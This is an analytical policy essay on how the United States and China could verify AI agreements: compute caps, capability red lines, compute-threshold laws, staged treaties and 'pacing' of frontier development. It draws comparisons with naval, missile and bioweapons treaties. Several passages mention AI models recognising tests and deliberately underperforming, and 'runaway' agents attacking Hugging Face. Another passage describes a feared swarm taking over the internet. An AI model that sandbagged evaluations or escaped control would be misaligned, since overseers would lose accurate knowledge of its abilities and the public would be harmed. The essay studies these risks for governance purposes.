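| Inspectors counting chips | Whether declared chips are there | Under 1 year |
| Timed replies | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years |
| Limits on connections | That groups of chips aren't training together | Under 1 year |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work took place | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor on each chip | What a chip is doing | 2–5 years |

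Baker and colleagues reach a similar judgement. They describe six layers of verification, three of which use hardware: features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They think a government could probably get around all three until researchers have done much more work. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. These need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal group.

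The hardware needed to verify a treaty was not fully ready by 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares 20 methods and finds that governments could already use physical inspection and power monitoring. A treaty would most need meters built into chips and proofs of how a model was trained, but the paper classes both as still in research and development.

### Accounting for the missing hours

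Inspectors don't have to understand everything a data centre does. They have to show that it couldn't have fitted a forbidden run into the time they can't explain. Suppose a centre has 10,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In a year it can do:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

| Cap on a training run | Share of the centre's year that a run at the cap would take | Share that inspectors must account for |
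|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 8% | 92% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 79% | 21% |

Accounting for 21 percent looks feasible, but 99.2 percent probably isn't, because even honest records are less precise than that. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP on paper may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough for five runs at MIRI's cap.

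All of this applies only to chips that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues treat hidden chips as a separate problem, and technical work tends to leave it aside. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of what a known cluster computes, but does not cover undeclared computing. Scher and Thiergart think searching for secret data centres might work if only those with more than 50,000 chips mattered. But a run at MIRI's cap needs only a thousand chips for a month. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is 290,000, enough for 290 such runs at once.

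Inspectors would also have to discover a forbidden run in time. As Daley says, if they discover it after the developer has trained and copied the model, they can report it but can't warn of it. They would have 29 days to discover a run at the cap.

### A cap that loosens by itself

A fixed cap also permits more capable models each year as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, as MIRI assumes, it will fall 27-fold in three years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Negotiators could keep lowering the cap, but then inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller runs.

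| Years after signing | What a run at 10²⁴ FLOP could match, in today's compute | Cap needed to hold ability steady | H100s needed to reach that cap in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 333 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 111 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 37 |

Thirty-seven chips would fit in a small room. After two years, a legal run could roughly match the main training phase of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and after three it could match a run almost twice the size of Qwen3-Max's.

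The threefold rate comes from years when thousands of researchers were free to look for better methods, so a ban on that research should slow the rate. Governments would then have to verify the research ban as well as the cap. Daley adds that developers can make a finished model more capable without another training run by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

### Why a model is harder to inspect than a chip

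A compute cap would be easier to check than a capability red line, because inspectors could look for the building and roughly one megawatt of power that a thousand H100 chips need. A model's capabilities are harder to check because the model is a file, and a company can copy it, change it or show inspectors one version while using another.

To check a capability red line, inspectors would first have to confirm that the model they were testing was the one in everyday use. They could compute a short digital fingerprint of its weights during the test and compare it with the fingerprint of the deployed model. If anyone had changed a single parameter, the two wouldn't match. Scher and Thiergart considered this nearly solved in principle and expected it to take one to four years. The weak point is again the hardware, because the inspected party would own the chip, and Nvidia's protections for confidential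 computing were not meant to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to it.

The test would then have to find the ability, if the model has it. A model that copies itself to another machine during a test can do so, but a model that fails may still have the ability. The testers may have given poor instructions, the developer may have trained the model to do badly, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Scher writes that no testing methods work reliably on models that are increasingly aware of being tested, and that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. Inspectors could use a sudden jump in test scores to decide where to investigate, but they couldn't treat a low score as proof that a developer had complied.

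Better tests would require more access, because testers might need to train the model further to see whether a hidden skill emerges, or to examine its internal workings. For a leading laboratory, granting this access is close to handing over the model, so access that could satisfy the first of Coe and Vaynman's conditions would violate the second.

American testers can download and test China's open models without permission, as CAISI's assessments show, but Chinese testers can't do the same with the leading American models. Beijing could reasonably complain that a red line enforced this way would catch only Chinese violations. Neither side could use this method to test a model that a company kept for its own research, and unsanctioned self-improvement would probably start in such a model.

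### Checking research itself

A red line on self-improvement covers how people and machines work together as well as what a model can do. Even if negotiators settled what counts as approval, inspectors would still have to find out who approved what inside a laboratory. The closest study, Scher's from June 2026, examines a ban on research that advances AI. That rule is stricter than the red line, but many of the study's 28 methods would suit both.

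Scher favours automated review for laboratories that have declared themselves. An AI system would read all of a company's code and report only violations, so no foreign inspector would have to see the rest. This is the nearest equivalent to the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. The review would work only if both countries trusted the AI system, the company couldn't trick it, and inspectors could be sure it had seen all the code. Auditors could also work at the laboratories permanently, as American regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

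Secret projects are the harder problem. Scher cites an earlier study that found developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. MIRI's draft agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A secret team could therefore do a good deal of research without breaking the rules on chips, although it would need many more chips to test its ideas at full scale. Scher suggests catching the team at that stage by reviewing large training runs for unfamiliar methods, but this works only if the team has to use a declared data centre.

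Scher, like Baker and colleagues, therefore relies heavily on whistleblowers. The American financial regulator pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could offer money and asylum. But a secret project needs fewer people as AI takes over the research, and Scher expects that eventually it may need only computing power. Whistleblowers would then become scarce around the time self-improvement became most dangerous. Scher is unsure whether countries could verify such restrictions at all.

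### Battleships, missiles and germs

Governments have faced similar choices before, and the results depended a good deal on what they chose to limit.

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Size, total tonnage and guns of large warships | Spies and newspapers | Held back battleship building until the mid-1930s |
| US-Soviet missile limits (SALT I), 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Limited launchers, while both sides put more warheads on each missile |
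| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No standing inspection system | The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme |

The naval treaty needed no inspectors because nobody could hide a battleship. Shipyards took years to build one, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". The same powers failed to limit armies and aircraft. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain didn't want them to discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

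Satellites can spot a large data centre and its power supply, but they can't show whether it holds AI chips or what those chips are computing. A cap high enough to concern only the largest sites would resemble the naval treaty, because those sites are as easy to spot as shipyards. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be closer to the limits on aircraft that nobody managed to agree on, because checking it would depend on knowing what happens inside the building, as with an aircraft factory.

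In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze much like SALT I but couldn't agree on it, because it would have needed inspectors. By 1972 they could count launchers by satellite, so SALT I limited launchers. They couldn't count the warheads inside the missiles, and the number of warheads kept growing. A compute cap has the same weakness. It limits something inspectors might be able to count, but better algorithms get more out of each permitted operation, much as engineers fitted more warheads onto each permitted missile.

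The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest treaty to a capability red line, since it bans a whole category of weapons without setting a numerical limit. Daley points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and that the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. These difficulties only partly explain why countries never agreed on an inspection system, because they also disagreed over export controls and research on defences against germs. Even after the Soviet programme came to light, the United States turned down routine inspections in the 1990s, largely to protect its own defensive research.

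The biological weapons ban is a discouraging precedent for signing a red line first and adding verification later. Even so, most governments seem to have kept the ban, perhaps because they had little use for the weapons.

### Who would enforce the rules at home

Each government would also have to make its own companies and officials obey. Critics of proposed AI treaties doubt that Beijing could. Local officials in China gain from growth and investment, so they may protect a successful AI company in their province. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, and this changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Local officials could hide a few thousand chips more easily than they hid emissions.

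Beijing can enforce rules it cares about, though. It regulates civil nuclear power strictly and accepts international inspections in that industry. A bigger worry is that the leadership itself might decide to cheat. China's regulators answer to the Party, so they would be in no position to object, and a Chinese engineer who reported the violation abroad would take an enormous risk.

The United States has a freer press than China and independent courts, which make a large illegal project harder to hide. But companies could use those courts to challenge inspectors for years, and American states compete for data centres much as Chinese provinces do. Baker and colleagues note that leading AI companies have in some cases broken their own safety commitments and silenced whistleblowers. They add that lobbyists appear to have turned Congress away from regulation by warning that strict rules would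 help China. Prosecutors say people in the American server industry helped smuggle chips, so evasion of the existing controls isn't only a Chinese problem. If the American government wanted to cheat, it could classify the project, which would keep most of the press and the courts away from it.

Opponents of an agreement would also use doubts about verification against it in domestic politics, probably more in Washington than in Beijing. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Americans wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspectors. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. They could point to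 many ways of cheating on a compute cap.

### Easier to check, harder to sign

A compute cap is easier to check than a red line because it limits something large, scarce and expensive, and the two governments resist it for the same reason. Inspectors can count chips, but to let them, China might have to reveal smuggled hardware, and both countries would have to open buildings that their armed forces also use. A red line without inspectors would require none of this, which helps explain why it looks so easy to sign.

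How much this matters depends on how tempting it is to cheat. By Coe and Vaynman's inequality, a ban on systems that escape their owner's control may need little or no checking, because a government would gain little by breaking it. A ban on running automated research for a month with nobody examining the results would need extensive checking, because the gain could be enormous, the work could succeed quickly, and a rival would have little chance of noticing. Making that ban credible would require foreign inspectors inside the leading laboratories, which would make the red line at least as hard to sign as a cap.

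Negotiators could make a cap easier to check and to sign by setting it higher. At 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would look for a few very large sites, and no Chinese run that outsiders know of would come near the limit. The largest American runs would still have to shrink, by a factor of about 13 if the rough estimates are right. But such a cap would allow models far beyond what MIRI considers safe, and if training became three times as efficient each year, a legal run would match today's largest runs within about two and a half years.

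## Proposals that join a compute threshold to a red line

Regulators can measure a model's training compute long before they know what the model can do. Some proposals therefore use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what happens next. Others begin with easy promises and add harder ones later, or require each country to slow down only if its rival does.

### Laws that use compute as a trigger

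The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials can't easily measure this, so the Act presumes it for any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model lacks these capabilities. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer has to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can put the same duties on a model below this compute threshold that it considers just as capable, and can change the threshold as the technology improves.

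California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a higher compute threshold and put their main duties on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10²⁵) | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | Above | Above |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents within 15 days | Below | Above |
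| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Below | Above |

No Chinese rule in force appears to contain a training-compute threshold, though scholars' draft laws do. Chinese companies that offer very large models in Europe are still subject to the EU's threshold.

Bills in California and New York suggest that a compute threshold is easier to enact without a ban on releasing dangerous models. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold but did not include the ban. New York's legislature passed a similar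 ban, but lawmakers dropped it in amendments agreed with the governor.

So politicians accepted a number that starts a duty and balked at a prohibition. But the prohibition they rejected was based on danger, not size, which makes it closer to a capability red line than to a compute cap. That is awkward for the view that red lines are the easy option. (None of these governments has tried to pass a cap, so there is no similar test of one.)

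A trigger also leaves more room for error than a cap. If negotiators set the trigger too low, the developer of a harmless model wastes some time on tests but isn't barred from building it.

### From a trigger to a ban

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest version of this design in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold, for which he gives no figure. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the model's release.

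This power covers only the release of a model. A version meant to enforce the Beijing red line would also have to cover models that companies keep for their own research.

The day after Amodei published the essay, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Washington was therefore willing to stop a model because of what it could do, without any threshold or agreed test. Beijing would find it hard to treat such a decision as a shared standard.

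If the two governments each promised to pass a law like Amodei's, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, developers would lose only testing time until a model failed. The laws would cover leading companies in both countries, whereas a threshold of 10²⁶ would have exempted every publicly known Chinese training run. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a developer starting from Qwen3-Max would reach 10²⁶ in a little over a year.

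Washington and Beijing would count FLOP the same way, but they could still disagree about which test results were unacceptable. Each could confirm that the other had passed a law but could not easily tell whether the other's officials had approved a dangerous model. Companies would have less reason to hide a large run than under a cap, because declaring it would trigger a test, not an automatic ban.

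American developers already face compute thresholds in Europe and California, but a national law would need support from an administration that dislikes regulation. China already requires many companies to assess and register chatbots before offering them to the public, so adding a compute threshold would be a small administrative change, although accepting a threshold that the United States had proposed would be a bigger political change.

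Yao Xu and Guo Borui, who wrote the Fudan article, argue that Amodei's threshold would help Anthropic because the company already pays for extensive testing, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers would face new costs. Part of this worry is easy to answer, because few universities could afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anyway. It would cost about ten million dollars, based on MIRI's estimate of a million for 10²⁴ FLOP. A revenue test like California's would also spare smaller companies.

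Their political objection is harder to answer. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries, and he would tighten export controls on China. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but members would have to reject "AI-powered repression". Beijing would see the testing rule and the chip controls as parts of one American plan.

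Critics can also call a trigger the first step toward a cap, with some evidence. Scher and colleagues include advance notice of large training runs in their own proposed path to a cap. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required disclosure, and a year later it called for government power to block releases. Amodei says governments may eventually need stricter measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

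Rules triggered by compute thresholds have not always become stricter. Trump rescinded Biden's reporting threshold, and California ended up with a weaker law than its legislature first approved. The two governments could agree that any change to the threshold or the duties attached to it requires both their signatures. That would reassure those who suspect the rules will tighten, but the threshold would soon go out of date. The EU lets the Commission adjust its threshold, but neither Washington nor Beijing would give the other that power.

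### Agreement by stages

On September 23, 2026, Amodei addressed the UN Security Council by video and proposed his three stages: a narrow ban, such as one on AI-made biological weapons, then verification, then a global alert system. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

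Both governments could easily accept the first stage. Both have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which already bans making biological weapons by any method. A promise not to use AI to make them would take nothing from either country, give neither an advantage and be simple to defend at home. Both governments would probably interpret the wording the same way. A secret breach would be hard to detect, but it would gain either government little that it couldn't already get by cheating on the existing convention.

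That is also why the ban would achieve little by itself. It covers only use, so companies could go on building models capable of helping a bioterrorist. If negotiators extended it to models with that ability, it would resemble the Beijing scientists' red line on weapons and raise the same difficulty over open models.

Trump has already endorsed part of the second stage. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Fluegel, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, 2025). The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found little substance in the announcement, which took up less than two minutes of the speech. Still, the announcement was a notable change of tone after more than two decades of American opposition to verification.

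Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Council at the same session for international safety standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The channels would include companies, which the US-Chinese arrangement leaves out. Both countries would give up some secrecy, because their companies would have to tell foreigners about their own failures. Incident reports would be useful to both countries but wouldn't restrict what anyone builds.

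Altman also said OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models since calling for a slower pace earlier that month.

Other speakers raised difficulties that Beijing could use in negotiations over the second stage. Roytburg reports that Pakistan's foreign minister warned against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said his staff had tried to use closed American models against OpenAI's runaway agents, but turned to an open Chinese model after the American models' safeguards blocked the requests. China could cite this whenever Washington proposed rules favouring closed models.

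Governments might sign the first stage, take the credit and lose interest in the rest. This happened with the biological weapons ban, which still has no inspection system. The US and Chinese governments have also shown that they can set up an incident channel without agreeing to any limit.

Supporters of a staged approach can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They wrote regular reviews into the treaty, and within three years they had agreed to phase the chemicals out. An AI agreement could likewise schedule joint tests of verification tools before anyone signed the first ban. But the comparison makes an AI agreement look easier than it would be, because chemical companies were developing substitutes for the banned products, and a government that gives up more capable AI has no comparable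 substitute.

### Slowing down only if others do

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a real pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop "under the same conditions", and each to verify that the others had stopped. Goldstein notes that the company's analysis never uses the word "China". Researchers at Fudan University concluded that both the United States and China would have to take part.

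The following month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not say when anyone should use these tools to slow development.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

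1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as an employee.
2. Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify compliance.

The first step has advanced fastest. Anthropic committed to it at once, and *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman promising to do the same. The idea comes partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In a deal between the United States and China, each country would have to trust the other's evaluators or send its own, which would bring back the risk of spying.

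The third step is much less developed. In November, Amodei (2026) described it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as pursuing coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Unlike a cap or a red line, a speed limit would let a system reach any size or ability as long as it didn't get there too fast. In December, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

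Verification is enough for such a deal only if neither side would rather race alone. Suppose each country values a joint slowdown at 3, a race at 1, and slowing down while its rival races at 0. Let q be the chance that the rival really slows down, and T the value of racing while it does:

value of slowing down = 3q

value of racing = T × q + (1 − q)

If T is 2, slowing down is better once q reaches 50 percent, so inspectors who raised q from 30 to 70 percent would change the better choice from racing to slowing down. If T is 4, racing is better at every value of q. Inspection would then help only if each side could respond to a violation fast enough to remove most of the cheater's gain.

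Amodei gives reasons for both a low and a high T. His fear of uncontrollable systems suggests a low T, because winning the race would be dangerous for the winner. But he also thinks a country with powerful AI could dominate one three years behind, which suggests a high T. Leaders in Beijing who read both arguments could reasonably wonder which one Washington would act on.

A slowdown would reduce American companies' growth and favour whichever country could use the time better. China could use it to build more chips. If the United States kept its export controls, China would have to accept both fewer imported chips and slower research. Amodei says pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, a claim that makes pacing easier to defend in Washington and harder to defend in Beijing.

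"Pacing" also has no agreed meaning yet. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht asks whether companies should define it by their models' capabilities, by how they allocate computing power, or by how they divide resources between existing models and new ones. Until they choose, almost any company can claim to be complying. Leicht also notes that not every leading American company supports the idea, that Trump has shown no interest, and that antitrust law may be an obstacle.

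Beijing rejected the September proposal, but Scott Singer thinks its reaction reflected the rivalry with Washington more than a permanent position. He thinks Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is the most hopeful reply to the sceptics, but it is less convincing because no Chinese company has publicly asked for a slowdown.

### Building the tools while keeping the lead

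The Institute for Progress (IFP) tried to turn the employees' request into policy. It proposed thresholds for risky automated research, beyond which the government would encourage companies to shift chips and staff to other work. Because these thresholds would be based on research activity and its effects, they are closer to a red line that triggers a duty than to a limit on compute.

Conditional rules can win agreement from people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects automated research to stall can accept a rule that applies only if it doesn't. IFP reports mixed evidence on whether it will stall. A simple forecast by METR predicts that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, but Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. As with red lines, a government may regret its promise once the condition applies to it.

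IFP proposes building verification tools before anybody needs them, and devotes six of its 23 recommendations to the subject. A consortium of government and industry would develop the technology, provide hardware for testing it, run prize competitions and build a fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would also look for ways to monitor foreign compute without permission. This work would be useful under either a compute cap or a capability red line, and the United States could begin it without a treaty.

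Seven other recommendations would extend the American lead through tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, action against distillation, and more electricity for data centres. Only two concern international cooperation, and one of these would use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification. IFP also wants to avoid putting more cautious countries at a disadvantage, but a Chinese reader would notice that the other seven recommendations favour the United States.

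The case for extending the lead is that it would allow more time for safety work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but the United States is only four to eight months ahead on most measures, so it probably couldn't slow down alone for that long and stay ahead. It might be able to with the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to see by 2028. But Washington would then need China's agreement less, so the plan could replace a deal instead of preparing for one.

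The plan requires Washington to pay for research and lose some chip sales, and Congress already favours tighter controls. Beijing would give up nothing by discussing guidelines, but it would be dealing with a government that was trying to keep China behind. The two sides might also interpret the thresholds differently, since neither has settled what counts as dangerous research. A breach would be hard to detect until the verification tools worked.

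In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, starts from a similar concern, that Beijing will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington threaten throttling to bring about a mutual agreement. This threat can work only if the United States would withdraw it in return for China's cooperation. In his third step, Amodei keeps the export controls during the talks but doesn't specify what China would have to do to get them lifted.

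The leverage may not last, either. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. If they are right, Washington would get more for relaxing the controls now than after China has learned to do without the chips.
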